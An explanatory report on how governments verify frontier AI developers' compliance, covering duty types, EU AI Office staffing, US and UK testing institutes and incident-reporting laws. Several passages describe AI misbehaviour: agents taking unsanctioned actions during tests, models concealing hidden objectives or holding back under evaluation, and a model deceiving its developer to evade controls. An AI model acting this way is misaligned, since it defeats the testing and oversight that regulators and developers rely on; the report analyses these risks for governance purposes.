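# Verifying frontier AI developers' compliance when states differ in their capacity to enforce

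## What has to be verified, and why does it matter which state does the checking?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by the amount of computation they use in training, sometimes together with their revenue. Many governments are now writing rules for these companies, and someone outside the company has to verify compliance with each rule. Verification means gathering evidence that shows, to a stated level of confidence, whether a party is following a rule. States differ widely in how much verification they can do.

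Suppose a developer has its headquarters in one state, trains its newest model in rented data centres in a second, and sells access to the model in fifty more. All fifty-two governments have agreed on two rules. Before release, the developer must test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and afterwards it must report serious incidents. The example is hypothetical but realistic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, warned that developers can rent data centres in other jurisdictions to avoid checks that depend on where the hardware is.

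Which of the fifty-two would notice if the developer skipped the test? The home state, where the developer has its legal seat and under whose law it mainly operates, can demand the test records and question the engineers. The compute-host state is the one where the data centres stand. Its officials can enter the building, count the chips and read the power meters, but the test results sit with the company abroad. The other fifty are market states: people there use the model, while the developer sits elsewhere. Their officials can open an account, put questions to the model and read whatever the developer chooses to publish. (One state can play all these parts at once, as the United States does for several developers.)

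Location matters because verification relies heavily on access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that many of the ideal technical tools for checking AI agreements do not exist yet, but that access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them. A state has that access if the company or the building is on its soil, and otherwise has to ask a state that does.

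A market state depends on others to learn about incidents during testing, which often takes place before a model has any customers. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Other governments learned of these events because the testers chose to publish their accounts.

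### The evidence each duty needs

Rules for developers impose four kinds of duty, and they differ greatly in how hard they are to check.

| Duty | Example | Evidence needed | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | Put a safety policy online | The document and its date | Any state |
| Follow a stated procedure | Run a named test before release | Test logs, staff testimony, a repeat of the test | The home state, or anyone to whom the developer opens its records and model |
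| Achieve a safety outcome | Release no model with a hidden objective | Evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour | Whoever can examine the model's internals, at present mostly the developer |
| Refrain from an activity | Carry out no training run above a set size | A full account of large-scale computing, declared and hidden | Home and compute-host states together |

An official with a web browser can check that a document exists, but not whether its contents are true. Checking that a company followed a procedure takes more effort but is still feasible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, classes such requirements as positive rules, meaning rules that require the company to run something. The verifier then only has to establish that the company ran it as declared. The UN Scientific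 Advisory Board also includes compliance with testing protocols among the things outsiders could verify now or soon.

A developer can follow a procedure exactly and still release a dangerous model. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier may prove that a model scored below the permitted threshold without showing that the threshold captures the danger that worried the legislators.

Checking safety outcomes runs into a logical limit. Suppose a rule forbids releasing a model with a hidden objective, meaning a goal that the model pursues but does not reveal. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) observe in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model which conceals such a goal under test leaves the same record as a model which never had one, so more tests of the same kind do not help. The problem is milder for dangerous capabilities. Testers know that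 a model can produce a working cyberattack once it does so, but a failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, that the testers prompted it poorly, or that it held back.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations, but Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for narrower outcomes, such as limits on demographic bias. Their position paper comes from a company laboratory, and they used a good deal of judgement in grading which laws demand unobtainable evidence. Their argument about identical test records does not depend on that grading.

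A duty to refrain poses a different difficulty, because the verifier has to show that something did not happen anywhere. Baker and colleagues start from nuclear practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, checks whether a state's declarations are correct and then whether they are complete. For AI, declarations are correct if the declared training runs took place as described, and complete if nothing subject to regulation, such as a training run or a data centre, went undeclared. A developer could hide a run inside a known data centre by misreporting what the chips did, or use a data centre that nobody has declared.

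Detection probability is the chance that a given amount of checking finds at least one breach if breaches exist. For a whole scheme, it is roughly the detection probability of the weakest check, because a violator needs only one gap. Suppose inspectors would expose a false declaration 95 times in 100 but a secret data centre only 20 times in 100. A calculating violator would build the secret data centre, so the scheme's detection probability is about 20 percent, however good the other checks are. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because this simplification ignores the cost of building a secret data centre, which is expensive.

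Bans also differ in when checking can start. Schwab and colleagues argue that a ban on what a model can do calls for testing beforehand, a ban on a particular use calls for policing conduct, and a ban on a harmful result relies on incident reports and liability afterwards. In the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, prohibitions dealt with what people do with a system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do, so most enforcement has to wait until harm has occurred.

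The fifty-two governments' testing rule is plainly a procedure. A developer breaches their reporting rule by failing to report a serious incident, so a verifier can confirm compliance only by showing that no unreported serious incidents occurred. Although the reporting rule also looks like a procedure, verifying it is much closer to proving that a secret training run never took place than to checking that a test was done.

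### Finding a breach and acting on it

Verification establishes whether a party has complied, and enforcement is the response if it has not, such as a fine, an order to withdraw the model, or a trade sanction. In nuclear safeguards, different institutions do these two jobs. The IAEA checks compliance and refers apparent non-compliance to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. A state can compel a company within its borders to obey, but no outside actor can do the same to a state that breaks an arms control agreement. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), states generally rely on reciprocity instead. The distinction between verification and enforcement is not always clear. Barring inspectors does not show that a party has broken the underlying rule, but an agreement can make the refusal itself a breach.

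Enforcement capacity is the staff, skills, money, legal powers and access that let a state detect and correct breaches. Willingness to use these is separate, and scholars of international agreements have long disagreed about whether capacity or willingness better explains compliance. Tallberg's *Paths to Compliance* describes two camps: enforcement theorists, who recommend monitoring and sanctions, and management theorists, who treat non-compliance as a problem to solve, chiefly by building capacity. If Chayes and Chayes (1993) are right in *On compliance* that no empirical procedure can establish how far states in general keep their agreements, counting violations cannot settle the dispute.

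It is useful for a verifier to know whether a particular state is unable or unwilling to enforce the rules. A regulator with four employees can look the same from outside as one with four hundred whose minister has told them to leave the national champion alone, since neither publishes findings. Training and borrowed experts would help only the first regulator. Sanctions might persuade the second government to enforce the rules, but they would only make the first state poorer. Offering help is a rough test, because a government that lacks only inspectors has reason to accept them. A refusal hints at unwillingness to enforce, but a government might also refuse because it legitimately fears that foreign inspectors would take industrial secrets.

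There is reason to expect states to be unwilling to regulate AI adequately. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued that AI's geopolitical benefits may make states reluctant to do so, and that opponents of regulation were already citing national competitiveness. Baker and colleagues thought that, as of mid-2025, lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be backing away from their more ambitious proposals because each side feared falling behind the other. Such positions can shift quickly, but the competitive incentive behind them is more durable.

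### Checking firms, checking states, and two ways to be wrong

If a home state may be unable or unwilling to supervise its developers, verification has to happen at two levels. States check firms, and other states or international bodies check whether those states supervise them properly. Ho and colleagues describe international checks that range in intrusiveness. The least intrusive is self-reporting, as in the Paris Agreement on climate change. The UN agencies for aviation and shipping go further and audit each country's supervision. The most intrusive checks are inspections like the IAEA's, in which international staff enter the facilities themselves. For AI, these would be large data centres.

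*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a middle option called jurisdictional certification, in which an international body would certify that a state supervises its firms adequately, instead of certifying each firm. Domestic regulators would still deal with the companies, so a state with a leading developer would not have to reveal its secrets to foreigners. The international body could also monitor firms directly for states that are short of staff, so many small regulators could share one pool of experts.

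The drawback of auditing a regulator is that the audit may show it has good laws and competent people without establishing whether a given company tested a given model. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, addresses part of this problem by assessing whether authorities carry out their rules as well as whether they have adopted them.

At either level, a check can miss a real breach or accuse a party that kept the rule, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Seth and Sankarapu cite a laboratory experiment in which detectors reading a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of its deceptive responses but also flagged 1 percent of the honest ones. If such a detector checked 100,000 honest responses and ten deceptive ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and about ten true ones, so roughly 99 in 100 alarms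 would be false.

An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive access, and finally a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers. They also suggest partial penalties as an option. All of this takes staff and access. A market state that has neither is left with two unattractive options, keeping quiet about its suspicion or accusing a foreign company based only on the raw alarm.

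*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) records a single allegation of secret, serious cheating under three extensively monitored arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow. Twenty-six years after the treaty on intermediate-range missiles took effect, the United States accused Russia of covertly developing and flight-testing a banned missile, and then withdrew from the treaty. Russia made several relatively minor or tenuous allegations of its own. Few observers think that either side ever attempted the worst violation, an arsenal far above the limits. That is mildly reassuring, but it also means that nobody knows whether the monitoring would have caught such a violation.

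### How AI differs from shipping

States have long enforced shipping rules unequally. The flag state, which registers a ship, must make it meet international rules. The port state, whose port a foreign ship enters, may inspect and detain the ship there. Many ships sail under the flags of states with little capacity to supervise them, and port inspection is meant to make up for that.

Schwab and colleagues find that developers in the United States and China build most of the leading frontier AI models. None of the twenty jurisdictions they studied hosts a frontier developer, though France and Canada come close. Each has to govern models from companies that it can neither license nor tax. Some of the twenty, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, are rich countries with experienced regulators, so they mainly lack legal power and access. Poorer market states also lack staff. The United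 States and China have two of the most powerful governments in the world, so if they fail to check their developers, it may well be because they do not want to.

Port inspection works because a capable state examines a ship that a weaker state has neglected. A market state that examines an American or Chinese model is usually the weaker party, and it has nothing to detain. It can block an online service, and the developer then loses some customers. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, the state cannot block it.

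The contrast has limits. Home states also have capacity problems because, as Trager and colleagues noted in 2023, much of the expertise needed to write standards is concentrated in a few private organisations. And compute-host states could come to resemble weak flag states quite closely, since a developer that dislikes supervision can rent data centres where inspectors are few, much as a shipowner can pick a lenient register. Baker and colleagues describe winning commitments from every state that hosts computing on this scale as an open challenge, and suggest, among other things, using export controls to keep AI chips in cooperative countries.

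## Which rules bind frontier developers today, and who has the staff to check them?

The European Union (EU) has some of the most demanding rules for frontier developers, though it hosts none of the leading ones. Under its AI Act, EU officials can demand access to a model, order changes to it and fine its developer. The United States is home to many of the leading developers, but its federal government has largely trusted the industry to police itself, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November 2026. State legislatures have stepped in, with frontier AI laws in California and New York and a measure in Illinois, SB 315.

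The table gives the main terms of six sets of rules, with laws shown as enacted. The thresholds are numbers of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Rules | Who is covered | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Anyone offering such a model in the EU; stricter tier presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy, summarise training content; in the stricter tier, also evaluate the model and reduce large-scale risks | European Commission, through its AI Office | The higher of €15 million and 3 percent of worldwide turnover | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
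| California SB 53 | Developers training above 10²⁶ operations; stricter duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports; Attorney General sues | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers, on thresholds close to California's | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
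| South Korea AI Basic Act | For its safety duties, the most advanced systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year | January 2026 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China, with no compute threshold | Security assessment and filing for services that can influence public opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service | August 2023 |
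| White House accord | Six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Outside auditors | None in law | Signed September 2026 |

### Who falls under the rules, and what a breach costs

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall into the EU's stricter tier but outside California's law altogether. The Commission can also place a model in that tier by designating it, as Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, written for the European Parliament's research service. A regulator can apply a computation threshold before anyone has tested the model, but the developer does the counting. When Schwab and colleagues applied California's threshold to Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, they had to use published third-party estimates, which put both companies below it. A regulator that cannot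 see the training records would have to rely on much the same kind of evidence.

The EU's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever it has its headquarters, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million. California can seek $1 million for a violation, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

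Larger fines can reduce how much checking a regulator needs to do. Suppose skipping a safety test saves a developer €6 million. If the regulator would impose the maximum fine of €600 million, the developer has a financial reason to run the test once the chance of being caught exceeds 1 percent. If the maximum were €1 million, the developer would still be €5 million better off even if it were certain to be caught. This calculation ignores lawsuits and lost customers, which could matter more than the fine. The EU might therefore deter many breaches with few inspectors if developers expect fines near the maximum.

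Developers may expect American pressure to weaken enforcement of the EU's AI Act, which would make its fines less of a deterrent. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) noted that recent EU antitrust fines on American technology companies had irritated President Trump. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, sees a risk that Washington will treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

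### What the duties ask for

California's law mainly requires developers to publish documents and report incidents. It also penalises developers that break their own safety frameworks, which could be much more demanding, but the state has to learn of the breach first. Schwab and colleagues describe a two-tier structure: the law defines frontier models by computation, then attaches duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU's rules, so a company that complies with one regime may not comply with the other.

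The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Dagens PS reports that most leading Western developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how to meet these duties, but that Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and will have to show its compliance some other way.

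These duties took effect in 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only a year later, from 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It has since sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August.

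China's measures go further than the American state laws in requiring a government check before release, at least for services that can influence public opinion. But they apply only to services offered to the public, not to models that a company only trains or uses internally. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so a frontier developer could pass it without anyone having tested whether the model can help build a weapon.

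The White House accord has no legal force. A signatory that dismissed its outside auditor would face embarrassment and might anger the president, but it would not be fined under the accord. The accord's practical value depends on what auditors are allowed to see and whether anyone outside the company learns what they find.

### About thirty-six people in Brussels

Three reports put the EU team that supervises the most advanced models at about 35 to 37 people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 staff in July. The Croatian site tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, relaying Politico, gave 37 officials and identified the team as unit A3, one of six units in the AI Office. Dagens PS cites an estimate of about 35 by the AI researcher Théophile Touzet, and a Commission official's figure of about 145 for the whole office. About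 a quarter of the AI Office therefore works on the models covered by the stricter tier.

AP's report from the end of July is harder to reconcile with the other counts. It said that the EU was expanding the AI Office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. If those 38 came on top of the existing unit, the total would be around 75. But 38 is so close to the other counts that AP may have been describing the existing unit as a new team. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short September item on a small Czech site, supports this reading because it still gave 36, though it may have repeated the July figure.

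The EU has 36 officials for this work, which Touzet thinks will probably take more than 150. AI Founders reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts signed an open letter asking the Commission for 160 by 2030, more than four times the present number. The signatories want stronger enforcement, so their figure is partly advocacy. With its current staff, AI Founders expects the EU to act selectively, mostly in response to complaints. A developer would therefore have little to fear for now if its staff and customers kept quiet. AI Founders thinks systematic enforcement would become realistic at about half the number requested.

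Dagens PS reports that recruitment is slow, largely because the EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to match private AI salaries. Unit A3 also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal, so Lucilla Sioli ran it while leading the whole AI Office. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to the post. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU telecommunications policy, but had not worked directly on AI safety.

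The unit can draw on other experts. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, and the Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. They can advise officials on what to look for in a model evaluation. This does more to fill gaps in skills than in staffing, because officials still have to write the requests, read the replies and build a case that would hold up in court.

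With so few people, the Commission's choice of targets matters. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, the risks that made headlines in the summer of 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Those were reasonable questions to ask first, but officials working on them cannot spend that time checking developers that have had no publicised incident.

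### Twenty-seven national authorities

The AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission and the member states. By 2 August 2025, each state had to designate a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that assess high-risk systems before they go on sale. The market surveillance authority also serves as the state's single point of contact.

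Most states missed the deadline for designating their authorities. Marcelin found that the Commission's list had eight of the 27 contact points in March 2026. By 17 June, nine states had designated both authorities, twelve had made partial progress and six had designated none, according to the tracker at artificialintelligenceact.eu. In November, *Ευρώπη* (2026), in the Greek financial newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος and again relaying Politico, still listed six states without an authority: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia. Another ten had taken only a provisional decision, leaving eleven that had finished, fifteen months after the deadline. The three counts measure slightly different things, so the rise from nine to eleven is only a rough sign of slow progress.

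Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against the states that are late in designating authorities. That could produce designations fairly quickly, since a government can name an authority by decree, but it would not give those authorities staff. The Act requires member states to report the money and people available to their authorities, which would be a much better measure of enforcement capacity than the number of designations.

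The delays matter less for frontier models than they might appear to, because only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. A developer cannot escape those rules by setting up in a state without an enforcement authority. The AI Office also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and those integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as a recruitment tool that a small company has built on someone else's model.

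Amendments to the Act have postponed some of that national work. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*, reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai that they moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The amendments also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual imagery of people without their consent. National authorities share responsibility for enforcing prohibitions, so a state without an authority already has an enforcement gap.

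The EU has, in effect, dealt with unequal enforcement capacity by moving supervision of frontier models from the member states to the EU level. Supervision for all 27 states therefore depends on one small unit, and a hiring freeze or political retreat in Brussels would affect them all at once.

### The American and British institutes

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a government body that tests frontier models. The American one, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. AP reports that it has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of the British AI Security Institute, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The United States, home to many frontier developers, therefore spends far less on its testing institute than the United Kingdom, a market state.

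CAISSI has problems besides its budget. AP reports that its director was hired and fired within days in April 2026. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to suit the industry. Others argue that being close to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

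If the critics are right, more money would not solve the problem, because a larger centre might test models better while the public and other governments still learned nothing from it. For a market state that relies on American testing, the end of publication is a more immediate loss than the small budget, because it could use published results without any access of its own.

The British institute has more money but is not a regulator. It can test a model that a developer provides and publish its findings, as it did in July 2026, but it cannot fine the developer or stop a release. Unit A3 in Brussels has strong powers but few people. The institute could help by sharing its evidence with Unit A3, if the terms under which developers gave it access allow this.

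Two general agencies administer California's AI law, one responsible for emergencies and the other for legal enforcement. The state can run much of the law without a testing laboratory, because clerks and lawyers can receive reports and sue over missing documents. Checking whether a company followed its published framework would require engineers and access to the company's records. New York assigned its law to its financial regulator, which is used to supervising large companies.

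### How much binding law other countries have

Most states have neither a frontier developer nor a unit like A3. Schwab and colleagues' mapping of twenty jurisdictions shows what rules such states have written. They chose these jurisdictions for their position in the AI economy, regardless of wealth, so the EU appears alongside Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

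The researchers read the primary texts and recorded each provision separately in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain conduct or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provisions in an area, they recorded that as a finding. This works better than counting laws, because a count would treat a national strategy that mentions testing the same as a statute that requires it. The results describe the rules as of 30 July 2026 and come from a working paper still under revision.

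Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas. Eleven address all four, but only five have more than one provision in each. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. The more precise definitions tend to appear in guidance and strategies, which carry no fines for noncompliance.

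Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires a model developer to have its model evaluated. The study treats risk assessment as a separate area, so a law that requires a company to assess its risks does not necessarily count as an evaluation duty. The distinction matters for verification because a company can assess risk on paper, whereas an evaluation produces test results that others can try to reproduce.

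Four in five of the institutions mapped have mandates older than general-purpose AI, such as data protection or consumer safety, and the duties they enforce usually fall on companies that deploy AI. These states have been building the ability to observe models, but almost every evaluation body lacks the power to act on what it finds, and the states have not acquired the authority to demand changes from developers.

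The EU's duty may also protect other states, because a developer trains one model for the whole world and a safety measure adopted for the EU may reach Kenya too. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. Christoph (2026) argues that AI compliance is divisible, because a company can sell the same model everywhere while giving full documentation only to Europeans. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that customising models for each market costs too much, so the code becomes a global baseline for its signatories. Both can be right, since safety measures built into the model would spread while the documents needed to verify them might stay in Europe, leaving Kenya with a safer model but no way to confirm that it is safer.

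The 22 percent measures only legal force, because Schwab and colleagues did not measure staff or budgets. It could therefore overstate or understate how closely developers are checked. It includes binding duties that nobody enforces but excludes voluntary arrangements through which skilled officials regularly test models, even if those arrangements reveal more.

### Twenty-four countries, judged from public documents

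*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, comes closer to measuring capacity. It assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. The assessment has 22 indicators across six dimensions, including law, institutions, technical evaluation, compliance and international cooperation. The writing group used publicly available information up to 31 August 2026 and asked readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

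Most of the countries were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. On some indicators, including incident reporting and the sharing of near misses, fewer than 30 percent of the sample (at most seven of 24 countries) had relatively stable arrangements. The assessment also found clear gaps in emergency response and in the exchange of risk information across borders.

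Public documents show fairly reliably whether an institution exists, but not whether it works. A founding decree can stay online after the director has resigned, and few regulators disclose that they have no one able to run a test. Public documents can also understate a government's capacity, since it may keep its most capable testers inside an intelligence service and publish nothing about them. The assessment deliberately excludes military uses of AI, so it leaves out some of this hidden capacity.

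The report's contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which have a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, and this is a reason for some caution. Researchers in Beijing wrote the report, and Zeng Yi of Renmin University led the programme behind it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also chairs the EU's scientific panel. None of this shows that the findings are biased, and they give no obvious advantage to any one country.

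The two studies used different samples and methods, and both found that institutions exist but have little power to verify compliance and do little of it in practice. Their findings are not fully independent, because both relied on documents that governments had published. Measuring capacity directly would require asking each regulator how many people could examine a frontier model next month, what they are allowed to see, and what happened the last time they found something wrong.

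## How far can regulators rely on developers' own reports?

A regulator with few staff usually begins by requiring developers to report on themselves. The developer already holds the logs of what its model did and employs people who can interpret them, so the regulator mainly needs time to read the reports. The duty also gives the regulator an easier case to prove, because officials who learn of an unreported incident can seek a fine for the missing report without showing that the model was unsafe.

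*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that for most types of AI incident, the early signs are visible almost only to developers, who also have the least institutional incentive to report them.

A report therefore helps verification only if someone can check it. The rule has to define which events trigger a report, set a deadline, name a recipient and require the developer to keep records. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission worries that the signs leading up to an incident are scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company notices the incident. The regulator also needs a second source to compare with the reports, because otherwise it can't tell whether a lack of reports means that nothing went wrong or that nobody reported it.

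Regulators can also use a second source to estimate roughly how many incidents go unreported. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, while journalists independently find 10, of which 6 are among the 40. Developers seem to have reported about 60 percent of incidents, so the true total would be around 67, with about 27 unreported. This method assumes that the two lists are independent, but spectacular incidents are likely to appear on both, so the number of unreported ones is probably higher.

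### The duties in Brussels, California and New York

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to track and report serious incidents, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act requires these reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines in days for the companies that signed it. The two shortest are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

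California uses the term "critical safety incident". The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of event:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if it leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
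- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

New York adopted the same definition in the final version of its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | EU | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | G7 Hiroshima Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Critical safety incident | Same as California | None; companies describe their practices |
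| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having good reason to believe it occurred; same 24-hour rule | None for incidents |
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases go to a suitable public authority | Office in the Department of Financial Services; same rule for urgent cases | OECD |
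| Confidentiality | Confidential under the Act | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 | Published |

New York's deadline is stricter in two ways. It is shorter, at 72 hours rather than 15 days, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, points out. The 72 hours also start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident happened, so it cannot delay reporting by leaving its internal inquiry unfinished.

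The EU's code requires much more in each report than California's form, which must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The code also requires the chain of events, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the corrective action and a root cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Developers must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* notes that the Commission has published a standard form, which should make it easier to compare companies.

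Record-keeping rules differ as well. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that follow the EU's code must keep their incident reports for at least five years and their documentation on each model for at least ten. California requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but its law has no similar rule for the logs behind an incident report, so an investigator who arrives a year later may have only the company's short description.

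Both American laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, relies on voluntary reporting. It produced a code of conduct that encourages developers to share information about incidents, and since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. Any government can read the answers, which helps market states that will never have access to confidential reports sent to Brussels or Sacramento. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and a company can describe a good procedure for handling incidents without disclosing any incidents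 it has had.

### Many small incidents, and those that nearly happened

Gomez and colleagues developed criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response, tested them on ten real cases, and used the results to look for gaps in California's SB 53 and the EU's rules. Neither regime adds up related incidents that are individually too small to report. Suppose a model, acting on its own, carries out twelve cyberattacks that each cause $100 million in damage and injure nobody. The total is $1.2 billion, but no single attack exceeds SB 53's $1 billion threshold, so the developer may have nothing to report. A lawyer could argue that the twelve attacks are a single incident because they have the same cause. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether repeats of the same failure count once or many times as an unsettled question.

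The EU's rules on digital resilience address this problem in finance by requiring banks and other financial firms to group incidents that share a root cause and assess them together. AI regulators could copy this approach quite easily for incidents at one developer. It would be harder across developers, since each company sees only its own logs.

The two regimes also don't require developers to report near misses. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the EU's code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Regulators receive data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident that did happen. California's fourth trigger, deception of the developer, is a partial exception because it applies even if no one was harmed. Schwab and colleagues found the same two gaps in the other countries they mapped,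 so governments without a frontier developer have not written stricter rules to compensate.

A rule that requires reports only after harm seems poorly designed for weapons assistance and stolen weights. The developer can see that its model helped someone with a weapon, but not what that person did next. Gomez and colleagues compare this design with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads. However, they read California's law slightly too broadly. The definition they quote, which covers stolen weights that lead to property damage, comes from the section on whistleblowers. A theft of weights must be reported as an incident only if it leads to death or injury.

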